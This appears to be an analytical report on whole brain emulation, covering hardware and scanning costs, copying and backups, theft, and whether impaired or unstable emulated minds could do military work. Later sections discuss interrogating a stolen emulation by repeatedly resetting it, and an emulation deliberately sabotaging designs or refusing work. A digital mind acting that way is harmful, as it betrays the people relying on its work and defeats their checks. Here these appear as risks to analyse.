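Actual simulations have been much slower than these ceilings. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe the run that the memo cites as a 2024 simulation at about 1/120 of real time. The run simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It was 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 times slower at 15 and 119 times slower at 30. The memo's figure is the slowest of these cases, and the firing rate in the fastest case is closer to ordinary brain activity.

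At 1/120 of human speed, an emulation would take about four months to do one day of thought, and 20 hours to have a ten-minute conversation. At 1/65, one day of thought would still take about nine weeks. Running an emulation would also be harder than what Lu and colleagues did, because their model couldn't learn, ignored signal delays and had less than a third of the synapses in the memo's estimate.

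In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a larger run, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, again without plasticity. The main calculation took nearly 50 minutes, but they do not state how much brain time it covered, so its speed relative to real time is unknown. Golosio and colleagues project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The largest network they had run was nearly 90 times smaller, although Futurism reported the projection as a demonstration of a network the size of the human cortex.

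Faster runs have been much smaller. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a specialised system that ran a small cortical circuit 20 times faster than real time. Golosio's team's model of parts of a monkey's visual cortex, with 4 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time. Simulating neurons in more detail requires bigger machines. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a mouse-cortex simulation that used 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. It has almost ten million neurons, about a nine-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

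The human-scale runs also avoid the memory problem in a way that an emulation couldn't. Their connections follow statistical patterns, so the computer doesn't need to store a particular person's synapses. The machine Lu's team used had less than 5 bytes of memory for each synapse. One CerebroSim method regenerates synapses from a random-number formula whenever a signal arrives, and in tests this helped cut memory use to about 22% of the original. The method works only because the connections are random and never change, and no formula could regenerate the memories held in a real person's synapses.

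These simulations also use their hardware poorly. They are limited more by memory and communication than by arithmetic, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on Lu's platform. CerebroSim achieved only about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. If an emulation did no better, 20,000 H100s would run it at about a fortieth of human speed. Simulating detailed neurons takes more arithmetic for each piece of data fetched, so an emulation might use its chips more efficiently. Even so, the first emulation seems more likely to be slower than a human than faster.

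### When does running slower save money?

The machine must be big enough both to hold the brain and to do the calculations in time. If M is the number of chips needed for memory, P the number needed to process the brain at human speed, and s the emulation's speed relative to a human, then:

chips needed = the larger of M and s × P

cost per subjective hour = chips needed × $2 ÷ s

Suppose an emulation running at human speed needs 20,000 chips for their memory but only 9,000 for their processing power. At half speed it still needs 20,000 chips, because it takes up just as much memory. Running it still costs $40,000 per hour of real time, but each subjective hour costs $80,000. At 1/120 of human speed, a subjective hour costs $4.8 million.

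If the chips work at only 1% of their peak, processing at human speed would instead need about 800,000 chips, at $1.6 million an hour. Running at half speed would halve the number of chips and the hourly bill, but a subjective hour would still cost $1.6 million. Slowing the emulation would keep reducing the hourly bill until about a fortieth of human speed, when memory requirements would prevent using fewer than 20,000 chips. Running any slower would make each subjective hour more expensive.

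CerebroSim shows both limits. The whole-brain model fits only on 4,608 or more nodes. Above that minimum, four times as many nodes ran it almost four times as fast, so a second of brain time cost about the same. But when the team doubled the number of nodes for a model half the size, efficiency fell to 71%, because the chips could no longer finish communicating while they computed.

A state willing to wait could try to reduce the amount of fast memory the emulation needs. LineShine's nodes each have 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory, and a similar machine could keep idle synapses in the slower memory. Golosio and colleagues found that moving some of their data off the graphics processors freed memory on those processors but slowed the simulation. The state could instead run the emulation at full speed for half the day, then save it and use the chips for something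 else. That would halve the bill even when memory determines the size of the machine, provided the emulation could be stopped and restarted safely.

### What would the scan cost?

The scan is a one-off cost for each person emulated. It depends mostly on how many microscopes are needed and for how long:

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Rough cost of microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $40 billion to $1.3 trillion |
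| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 900,000 | $70 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | $1 billion to $4 billion |

The electron microscopy figure is scaled up from an estimate for a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest machines, each with 91 beams, would take about four years to scan one. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way, although the memo describes it as having happened. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning it at the same rate would take about 192,000 microscope-years. The survey separately cites an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which is reasonably close.

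The memo's estimate for the scan is about $100 billion, which looks low. According to the survey, an advanced electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, plus a similar amount for maintenance over three to five years. The fastest machines are presumably near the top of that range. At the survey's running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, the scan would cost at least $1.7 trillion, although a large dedicated facility should be cheaper.

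Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue 16 to 24 times by soaking it in a gel that swells, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. It can also label particular proteins, such as the receptors that electron microscopes can't distinguish. In the best demonstration so far, LICONN, researchers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. If each microscope cost $300,000 and was used for four years, the equipment would cost about $70 billion.

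The much lower estimate assumes that engineers can combine LICONN's sample preparation with a microscope design called ExA-SPIM, which is 56 times faster but doesn't yet have the necessary resolution. The memo gives three prices for this scan, all based on 16,000 microscope-years. Buying 16,000 microscopes at up to $250,000 each and finishing in a year costs about $4 billion. Building the same microscopes from parts costs $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, which the memo rounds to $1 billion to $2 billion. Buying about 4,000 and using them for four years costs about $1 billion. So a state can save money by scanning more slowly, building its own microscopes, or both.

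These prices cover only part of the cost of a finished scan. The one-year version would also need chemicals and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers that the memo doesn't price. Hardware to store the compressed images, about 10 exabytes (10,000 petabytes), might cost another $100 million to $500 million. One round of staining labels only four to six kinds of protein, so labeling a full set of receptors might require imaging the brain several times.

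Correcting the wiring diagram could cost more than imaging the brain. In the human fragment, reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or $3 trillion at $10 an hour. PATHFINDER, a recent AI system, reportedly lets proofreaders work 84 times faster on high-quality images. Even at that speed, proofreading would cost about $36 billion, so a scan costing a few billion dollars is possible only if AI does nearly all the proofreading. AI is improving fast enough that it is reasonable to assume it will.

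### Learning the update rules

A scan shows the brain at only one moment. To make the emulation learn like a person, its makers also have to find out how each type of neuron changes with experience. They could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, fix them chemically at chosen times and measure the molecules inside. Fixing kills the cell, so each cell can be measured at only one point in time. Each measurement would cost perhaps $30 to $100.

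The total cost depends on how many measurements are needed, which nobody knows. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, ten million would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rules. If the rules depend heavily on chemistry and on neighbouring cells, even 100 million might be too few. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain, and spending more on the same experiments wouldn't fix that.

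Researchers could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse. This would show the whole process of change, whereas an experiment shows only one moment of it, but it would currently cost far more, at $20,000 to $2 million per simulation. Better algorithms could make simulation cheaper than experiments. With either method, most of the spending should be needed only once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in their update rules. A second emulation would therefore cost much less to create than the first, although it would need its own scan.

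Some of the work can't be sped up by spending more money. Neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and preparing brain tissue takes at least several weeks. A careful team would also emulate a mouse first, in case the scan was missing something important. With about $10 billion for equipment and superintelligent AI doing the design and analysis, the memo's most optimistic estimate is about six months, and it could easily take more than a year. Without such AI, it would take far longer.

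### How many emulations could a state run?

The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI computing will reach about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips each, that would be enough to run about 2,000 emulations. This estimate is rough, partly because the forecast measures processing power, while memory determines how many chips an emulation needs.

No state could use all of the world's AI computing. With 1% of it, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, a state could run about 20 emulations, at about 20,000 chips each, for $7 billion a year. If each emulation needs 40,000 to 56,000 chips, the state could run only seven to ten. A government that took over a tenth of the world's AI computing in an emergency could run 70 to 200, but this would take chips from AI systems that its armed forces and economy might need more.

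How much thinking emulations could do depends on their speed. Twenty emulations running around the clock at twice human speed would do as much thinking as about 160 people working 40-hour weeks. At a fortieth of human speed, they would do as much as about two people.

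## What is lost if emulations cannot be reliably copied?

A state that can run only seven to twenty emulations loses less from unreliable copying than most writing on emulation implies, as long as it can save and restart them. It would lose the chance to staff whole organisations with copies of one mind, but it couldn't afford the computers for that anyway. An emulation that can't be saved is a much worse investment, because a single hardware fault could destroy several billion dollars' worth of work.

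### What "cannot be copied" might mean

Being unable to copy the stored file is the least likely problem. An emulation on a digital machine is a list of numbers, which computers can copy perfectly. The list would take up about 3.5 petabytes if the emulation's makers keep every synapse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the price of cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte per month, so a spare copy would cost about $70,000 a month to store, less than running the emulation for an hour. Saving a snapshot from which the emulation can restart takes some care, because all the chips have to stop at the same time step and the program must also record any signals still in transit. But supercomputer operators already save long calculations this way.

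At first, there will almost certainly be too little hardware to run a second copy. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), an economist's forecast of a world full of emulations, treats copying as easy whenever blank hardware is available. If each emulation needs 40,000 to 60,000 chips, little blank hardware will be available, and a state might have a hundred copies of an emulation's file but only one machine that can run them.

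Copies might also start normally and then drift apart or fail. Some drift is likely even with identical inputs, because large parallel machines often don't add numbers in the same order each time, which causes small rounding differences. The brain's chaotic dynamics would magnify these differences until the copies were thinking about different things. This is harmless as long as both remain plausible versions of the same specialist.

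Failure is a more serious problem. The memo suggests that incorrect update rules could push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach. But copies of one file share its faults. If the rules for forming memories are wrong, the copies might all break down at roughly the same subjective age. The owner could then learn that age from the first copy to fail and retire the others before they reached it.

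An emulation would be hardest to copy if it ran on analogue hardware, which represents quantities as voltages or currents instead of digits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers cannot train a neural network once and copy its connection strengths from one analogue device to another, because each device stores them with slightly different errors. They have to train the network, or at least fine-tune it, on the machine that will run it, and they may have to do so repeatedly because the stored values can drift. This is called "mortal computation", because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

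A state might accept emulations that cannot be reliably copied if they ran faster. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes BrainScaleS-1, an analogue system whose neurons typically run 10,000 times faster than biological ones. At that speed, an emulation would live through 27 years in a day. But each 20-centimetre wafer holds only about 200,000 simple neurons and 43 million synapses, so a human brain's synapses would fill about four million wafers.

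Even an analogue emulation could be copied to some extent. The brain scan is a digital file, so the owner could load it into a second analogue machine and calibrate that machine separately. *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (2024) describes a small example in which one neuron on a chip was calibrated and the others were allowed to differ from it by up to 20%. A network trained in simulation still produced similar results on the chip. Nobody knows whether a person's memories would survive errors of that size. The second machine would also lack everything the first emulation had learned since the scan, unless the designers had built in a way to read out the first emulation's current state.

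Finally, a state might be able to copy its emulations but refuse to, for fear that a rival would steal one.

### Which benefits need many copies at once?

Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that the most dramatic consequences of emulation come from copying, not just backups. A backup protects one worker from death, while copying produces new workers who need no upbringing or training. Their number could grow as fast as factories built computers for them. Hanson thought emulations would displace human workers even if scanning were very expensive and volunteers very rare, because a single contract lawyer willing to be copied could take over much of the market.

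Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes in more detail what an organisation could do with copies. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, including by agreeing to their own deletion.

The simplest benefit of copying needs only one running emulation. Its operators save it when it is rested and alert, then start every short task from that state. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, and notes that the emulation loses what it learned from the task. For longer work, the operators could save a new state after the emulation has studied the background material, and start each subtask from there.

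At early prices, restarting an emulation from a saved, rested state would avoid most of the $640,000 of computing that eight hours of sleep would use at human speed. But the restarted emulation would know nothing that had happened since the save, so somebody would have to brief it, and ten minutes of briefing would cost about $13,000. Frequent saves would also be expensive. Hanson expects mature emulations to afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes, but for an early one, a day's worth of such copies would fill about an exabyte and cost $20 million a month to store, unless the operators recorded only what had changed.

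Restarting also limits changes of loyalty. Shulman proposes testing a mind exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of its software, and then replacing each working copy with a fresh one before its experiences can alter its values. A state with one machine could restore its only emulation to its tested state every week. It would lose each week's memories, so this would suit an analyst better than a weapons designer.

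Shulman's idea for inspecting secret sites might also work with very few emulations. Two states that distrust each other could admit joint teams of emulated inspectors, who would send out only short, public messages and then return to their saved states. The inspectors could look at the sites without taking the secrets home. Both states would need to trust the computer that held the inspectors, which would be difficult, but a treaty might need only one emulation from each side.

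All of this depends on the emulation consenting, or at least not resisting. Shulman points to a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard a restart as no worse than forgetting an evening.

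A country with a single machine could test only a few training methods. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best performers as templates for the next round and deleting the rest. With one machine, the trials would have to run in sequence, each starting from the same saved state. A one-month course at human speed would cost about $58 million in computing. Testing ten versions would cost the same in sequence as in parallel, but would take ten months instead of one. A thousand versions would take 83 years. A military could reasonably compare a few ways of teaching an emulation to read radar data, but it couldn't run enough trials to produce a better engineer by repeated selection.

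Staffing an organisation with copies of one vetted mind requires many machines. Shulman suggests that a government could copy a trusted saved state billions of times to fill an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. But a government with 1% of the world's AI computing could fill only a small office this way.

A military might not want to rely heavily on copies of a single emulation. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, Hanson argues that copies which have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind. An organisation that keeps restarting a single version would therefore innovate less, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also thinks that ordinary contracts and property rights would provide most of the coordination that Shulman wants from shared values. A military would face the further danger that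 an enemy who learned to deceive one copy could deceive all of them. Hanson concedes that all the workers in some range of tasks might naturally be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result.

### Would a society of copies accept losing 90% of its members?

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If the inhabitants are individuals who care about their own survival, a 90% chance of death is a very good reason not to attack. A superorganism might attack anyway, because it could quickly replace its lost members as it built new hardware "using the spoils of war". If it would regard the loss as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day, as Shulman argues, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter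 it.

A country that strikes first cannot rely on saved emulations to recover from retaliation unless copying is cheap, because retaliation would also destroy the computers needed to run them. Suppose a country has ten emulations, each on its own machine, and loses nine of the machines. Replacing them with supercomputers of El Capitan's class, at about $600 million each, would cost $5.4 billion. The country would have to find the money and the chips after an attack that had probably also wrecked its power stations and factories. It could not count on seizing much from the other country, which its own first strike had destroyed.

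The thought experiment also assumes that emulations make up the whole society. A state with ten emulations would still have millions of human citizens, and 90% of them would die with no backup. Its leaders would have the same reasons to fear retaliation as leaders do now. If half of the restored copies also failed, or the emulations ran on analogue machines that nobody could read, even the emulations would have reason to fear retaliation.

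A state could still gain a more modest benefit by keeping backups of its emulated specialists in several distant places, which would make them hard to kill. Assassins have killed a number of Iran's nuclear scientists since 2010, and each death took away knowledge that was difficult to replace. If an emulated scientist were attacked, the state would lose a machine and whatever the scientist had learned since the last backup. The state would need to restore backups reliably, but it would not need to run two copies at once.

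### Spreading the cost of the first emulation

Suppose a state spends $5 billion to produce its first emulation, with $3 billion going on the update rules and testing and $2 billion on the scan. Call these R and S, and let n be the number of emulations. If every emulation comes from the same scan, then:

one-off cost per emulation = (R + S) ÷ n

If each one needs its own scan, the state can share only the cost of the rules:

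one-off cost per emulation = R ÷ n + S

If only a fraction p of the emulations work, the cost per working emulation is the result divided by p.

| Emulations started | All copies work | Half the copies fail | New scan for each, all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $5 billion, with an even chance of getting nothing | $5 billion |
| 10 | $500 million | $1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 1,000 | $5 million | $10 million | $2 billion |

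Needing a new scan for each emulation would be far worse than having half the copies fail. A thousand scans would cost about $2 trillion, roughly twice what the United States spends on defence in a year, and would require a thousand brains. If half of those emulations also failed, each working one would cost about $4 billion. Digital emulations are unlikely to need a new scan each time unless the law or the volunteers insist on one emulation per person. But a state that wanted a thousand different specialists would also pay roughly $2 trillion, and one that wanted ten might consider $2.3 billion each a fair price.

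The figures for failed copies are too pessimistic in one respect, because the state still has the file and can try again. A failed copy costs the computing it used before anybody noticed the failure. If bad copies break down within a week, each one wastes about $13 million, so getting ten good emulations would cost about $130 million extra, which is small next to $5 billion. If they break down after a year, each one wastes $700 million, and the state may have been relying on its work in the meantime. How early the failures appear therefore matters more than how many there are.

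Running costs further weaken the case for copying. Copying spreads the cost of creating a mind, but each copy needs its own machine. An emulation with all its synapses would cost $700 million a year to run, so a state with seven copies would spend about as much running them each year as it had spent creating the first. A thousand copies would cost $700 billion a year and use roughly all the AI computing in the world. Hanson assumes in his book that emulations are cheap to make, so his conclusions about copying don't apply to emulations this expensive.

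Copying would matter more if the first emulation cost more. The memo quotes Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey and guesses that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, give or take a factor of ten or more. If it cost $50 billion, a state would need to run about 70 copies for a year's running costs to match the one-off cost. It couldn't run that many without using several percent of the world's AI computing, so in practice each emulation's share of the one-off cost would be very large.

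Training is the other one-off cost. Hanson compares it to writing software, which a company pays to develop once and then sells many times. Two years of training at human speed would cost $1.4 billion in computing. Spread over ten reliable copies, that is $140 million each. If the emulations ran on analogue machines that nobody can read, the state would have to pay the full $1.4 billion to train each one, or use emulations that know only what the original person knew at death.

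### Theft

If an owner can copy an emulation, a thief can too. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy might enslave millions of copies in hidden places. Shulman expected the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any existing software, because businesses spend so much more on labour than on software.

For a military, the theft of an emulation would be worse than the theft of a document, because the thief could question the emulation. Saved states, which make an emulation useful to its owner, would also make it easier to interrogate. If it refused to answer, the thief could return it to its saved state and try another approach, as many times as the thief's computing power allowed, and the emulation would never remember the earlier attempts. A rival that stole an emulated commander could also present it with an imaginary crisis and see what it decided.

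Early emulations have some protection from theft because they are so large. Sending 3.5 petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about a month, and a competent security team should notice. An insider would need to smuggle out more than a hundred of the largest hard drives. The thief would also need tens of thousands of chips to run the emulation, so only a major power or one of the biggest technology companies could use it soon. But a rival could keep the file until computing became cheaper, and the emulated specialist's knowledge of submarine design or war plans might still be valuable ten years later. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) links much of the danger of emulation to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

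A worried state could forbid copies, but then a fire or sabotage could destroy its only emulation. It would probably do better to keep one or two encrypted backups offline, with the keys divided among several officials. It could also deliberately bind the emulation to its hardware. Hanson imagined emulations in physical bodies, with skulls that self-destruct if anybody breaks in, and an analogue machine with no way of reading out its state would have a similar effect. The owner would then be unable to save the emulation's new memories, and whenever the machine failed would have to go back to the original scan, which would also need guarding.

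## Could an emulation with impaired thinking or an unstable mind do military work?

An impaired emulation could probably do some military work, as long as people can easily check its answers and each task ends before its faults build up. It would be far less useful in a job where one mistake can cause a disaster, because its owner would struggle to show that it was safe. An unstable or disloyal emulation might be worse than none, since it could make mistakes on purpose.

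### How errors in the model become errors of mind

Different flaws in the software would cause different mental problems. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives several examples. Synapses seem to be where the brain stores memories, so if the tracing software misses some, the emulation may lose old memories or remember them wrongly. If the program's time step is too long, neurons start firing together when they shouldn't. Shortening the step fixes this, but halving it roughly doubles the computing needed, so cheap emulations are more likely to have the problem.

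| Error in the model | Likely effect on the mind | Nearest human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Missing synapses | Old memories lost or distorted | Amnesia for events before an injury |
| No lasting plasticity | No new memories | Amnesia for everything after an injury |
| Slightly wrong plasticity | Gradual changes in learning, mood and personality | Long-term drug use |
| Time step too long | Neurons firing in false synchrony | Possibly a seizure |

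Errors too small to notice one at a time may add up. Geneticists who studied more than 200,000 people linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. Linssen and Koene suggest that a brain model's many small simplifications could likewise have large effects together.

### An emulation that cannot learn

Signals still pass through a frozen emulation, and its synapses may strengthen or weaken for a few seconds. But it would probably behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes, because it lacks the changes in synaptic strength that last for hours and the growth and pruning of synapses over days and weeks.

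The closest human case is Henry Molaison, known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events, but he scored 112 on an IQ test afterwards, slightly higher than before. He once kept the number 584 in mind for about 15 minutes by rehearsing a scheme for remembering it, but he forgot both the number and the scheme soon after the conversation moved on.

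Molaison had a job at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames. After six months he still couldn't describe the work or the building. A military that treated a frozen emulation as an ordinary employee should expect similarly limited work. It would get more from the emulation by giving it tasks that take a minute or two and use skills the original person already had.

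Unlike Molaison, a frozen emulation couldn't learn skills through practice. Over three days, Molaison got steadily better at tracing a star while watching the pencil in a mirror, even though he didn't remember the earlier sessions. That kind of learning requires plasticity but not the hippocampus, so a frozen emulation could never get used to an unfamiliar display or a simulated body.

Written notes would help only a little. Suppose the emulation can hold a train of thought for ten minutes and reads 250 words a minute. A 1,000-word briefing would use up four of those minutes. A 50-page file would take about an hour, and the emulation would forget the beginning before it reached the end.

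### An emulation that learns wrongly

If the update rules include plasticity but get it slightly wrong, the emulation will learn, though not as the original person did. The 2026 memo compares this to chronic drug exposure. The emulation would be recognisably the same person, but with altered learning, emotions and personality.

The memo contrasts the brain's tolerance of lost tissue with its sensitivity to chemical changes. Its evidence for this sensitivity is that antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and a single variant of the COMT gene all affect the mind. Losing sleep does too, partly by disrupting the protein production that helps fix new memories in place. Linssen and Koene explain that the COMT enzyme breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain, where more dopamine is associated with better working memory.

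This contrast is too simple, because Molaison lost only a small amount of tissue and it ruined his ability to remember, so the location of damage matters a lot. Some of the chemical evidence is also less alarming than it sounds. Both common versions of the COMT gene occur in healthy people who hold down jobs. Since 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration has let pilots fly on certain antidepressants after a period of stable treatment.

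But these are all changes that people can tolerate. Regulators don't approve antidepressants that drive most patients mad, and gene variants that severely damage the brain don't become common. No similar process will have removed the worst errors from an emulation. Linssen and Koene think that low-quality emulations could develop mental disorders not found in nature. Long-term drug use is therefore probably a fair comparison for a good early emulation, but it probably understates how impaired a bad one would be.

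### What can impaired people still do?

Sleep loss is the most useful human comparison, because researchers can impose it on healthy volunteers and measure what happens. They usually report an effect size, g, which is roughly

g = (average score when rested − average score without sleep) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If g is 0.5, the average sleep-deprived person scores at about the 31st percentile of rested people.

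*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges) combined 147 tests from 70 articles on people who had stayed awake for up to two days. Sleep loss harmed attention most. The effect size for lapses in simple attention tasks was 0.78, which would put the average sleepless person at about the 22nd percentile of rested people. For accuracy in reasoning it was 0.13, or about the 45th percentile, and could have been due to chance. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* also reports more harm to alertness and sustained attention than to working memory. Making the memory task harder did not increase the effect of sleep loss.

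Control over the pace of work may matter too. Koslowsky and Babkoff's *Meta-analysis of the relationship between total sleep deprivation and performance* combined 27 studies and found that sleep loss did more harm when the task set the pace than when people could choose it. An impaired emulation might therefore cope better with reading captured documents than with watching a radar screen.

Learning is more fragile than reasoning. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, another pair of meta-analyses, found an effect size on memory of 0.62 when people lost sleep before learning something and 0.28 when they lost it afterwards. This somewhat supports the memo's view that the mechanisms of learning are delicate.

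Ordinary tests can also miss serious harm to judgement. Investigators concluded that sleep-deprived operators contributed to the Chernobyl meltdown, the grounding of the Exxon Valdez and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but scientists had trouble reproducing such failures in a laboratory. WSU News' *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment that came closer to doing so. The researchers kept half of 26 volunteers awake for 62 hours. The volunteers learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to, and then the researchers reversed the rule without warning. The sleepless volunteers were much worse at adapting. An emulation with faulty plasticity might likewise do well until an enemy changed tactics, and then keep responding as before.

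Evidence from soldiers is mixed. In *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers*, Erez, Lieberman and colleagues (2024) followed 28 Israeli soldiers through a 96-hour combat exercise. The soldiers hiked 108 kilometres with heavy loads and slept less than 13 hours in total. They became much more tired and less vigorous, but their average reaction time did not change significantly. The seven soldiers who took at least 400 milligrams of caffeine a day reacted faster than the rest, but reported less self-control.

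This is weak evidence that damaged minds stay useful, because the soldiers were fit, highly trained and about 20 years old, the study had no rested group for comparison, and the reaction test involved only pressing a space bar. In an earlier study by Harris Lieberman and colleagues, 31 men from an elite US Army unit slept for about three hours during 53 hours of simulated combat, and their vigilance, memory and reasoning all got substantially worse. They were also short of water and food, so sleep loss was only part of the cause.

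Mood got worse in both studies, as it usually does. *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 1,932 participants, found that sleep loss harmed mood more than thinking or movement. An emulation could likewise keep most of its intelligence while becoming very unpleasant to work with.

Isolation could harm an emulation's mind even if the brain model were perfect. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small room. Goggles let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs limited their sense of touch. Most gave up within a few days. They had trouble concentrating and did worse on mental tests, and many hallucinated. An emulation that communicates only in text, with no simulated body or surroundings, would have even less to sense. This would be the cheapest way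 to run an emulated analyst, but it might drive the analyst mad.

Confinement is milder in simulated space missions, because the crew members have company. *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction* reports on NASA crews who took tests of speed and accuracy inside a mock spacecraft. The missions also included periods of sleep deprivation, which makes it harder to tell how much of any effect came from confinement.

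These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Tired people recover after sleep, but an emulation's faults last until somebody fixes the model. A living brain also adjusts itself when something goes wrong, and an emulation may lack the chemistry to do so. But an emulation's operators could try remedies that doctors cannot. If the model included the right receptors, they could block them to imitate caffeine, see whether the emulation thought more clearly, and undo the change if it didn't.

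### Would a feverish, drunk emulation be worth having?

Optimists argue that a brain is probably less sensitive than ordinary software to small changes in the underlying machine. Slightly wrong physics would be like a slightly wrong temperature or chemical balance, which living brains routinely survive. They think an emulation that thought like a person with a mild fever and a few drinks would be a remarkable achievement and still useful. The memo also says an upload might turn out "effectively drunk or insane", but concludes that nobody could get useful work from an upload without high confidence in its fidelity.

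An economic argument for the pessimists is that a mind slightly worse at everything can be far less valuable if nobody catches its mistakes along the way. Many jobs are a chain of steps that all have to go right. If each of n steps has a chance q of being done correctly, the whole job has a chance qⁿ of succeeding. An engineer who gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly 82% of the time. At 90% a step, the figure is 12%. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

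An emulation with impaired thinking could still do some military jobs whose results are easy to check, such as codebreaking. If an emulated cryptographer proposes a way to recover an enemy's key, a cheap computer can test in seconds whether the resulting key decrypts the messages. If the emulation is right once in ten attempts, its owner can discard the other nine. The impairment makes each success more expensive but no less valuable. This no longer holds if the impairment prevents the emulation from ever having the necessary idea, as it might for the hardest ciphers.

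The pessimists are right that an emulation with impaired thinking or an unstable mind should not do missile warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one, though he could not confirm this in the few minutes available. An emulated officer with poor judgement could mistake a false alarm for an attack, or the reverse, and any check would come too late. An emulation that was right 99 times out of 100 could still be much too dangerous to use.

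Most military jobs fall somewhere between these. Engineers can test an emulation's propeller design in a water tank before anyone builds a submarine around it, but they may not discover for years that the blades crack. An owner could widen the range of useful jobs by hiring more people to check the work, but those people would need some of the expertise that the emulation was supposed to supply.

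### Distress, refusal and sabotage

An emulation might also do bad work because it is miserable. It would wake up to learn that its body was dead and that it now lived in a military computer. Linssen and Koene expect that even a faithful emulation's personality, desires and goals could change after such an upheaval. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares an emulation's position to a very small child's, because it depends on others for its survival and its entire world. Anybody with access to the computer could erase it or alter its mind. Unlike a child, it would understand this as an adult would, and it might never become independent.

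Captive specialists can do excellent work. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police put Andrei Tupolev and other arrested aircraft engineers into a prison design bureau, where they designed the Tu-2, a successful bomber. Their captors could check the design by flying it. But when Germany forced concentration camp prisoners to build V-2 missiles, some prisoners sabotaged them, for example with weak welds that might pass for poor workmanship.

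Impairment would make sabotage harder to detect, because the owner of a damaged emulation already expects mistakes. A loyal but confused emulation and a clever, hostile one could hand in the same faulty design. An emulation that openly refuses to work is much less of a problem, since it wastes only money. Even so, a week's strike could cost over $13 million.

An owner could offer an emulation contact with family, pleasant simulated surroundings or a promise never to delete it. Such offers would probably work better than threats, because a frightened emulation has more reason to hide its mistakes.

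### Could it pass the screening for nuclear weapons work?

The US Department of Defense has a Personnel Reliability Program for people who guard, handle or control nuclear weapons. Candidates go through a background investigation, a medical records review and an interview. After they join, supervisors, doctors and colleagues have to report anything that might affect a member's reliability, and a commander can suspend someone who starts taking a drug that clouds judgement. During the 1970s and 1980s the programme removed several thousand people a year, a few percent of those enrolled.

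An early emulation would have great difficulty meeting this standard. The original person might have had a spotless record, but that record describes a different brain, one with real chemistry. If the best available description of the emulation is that it resembles a person on an unknown drug, a commander following the programme's logic would suspend it immediately.

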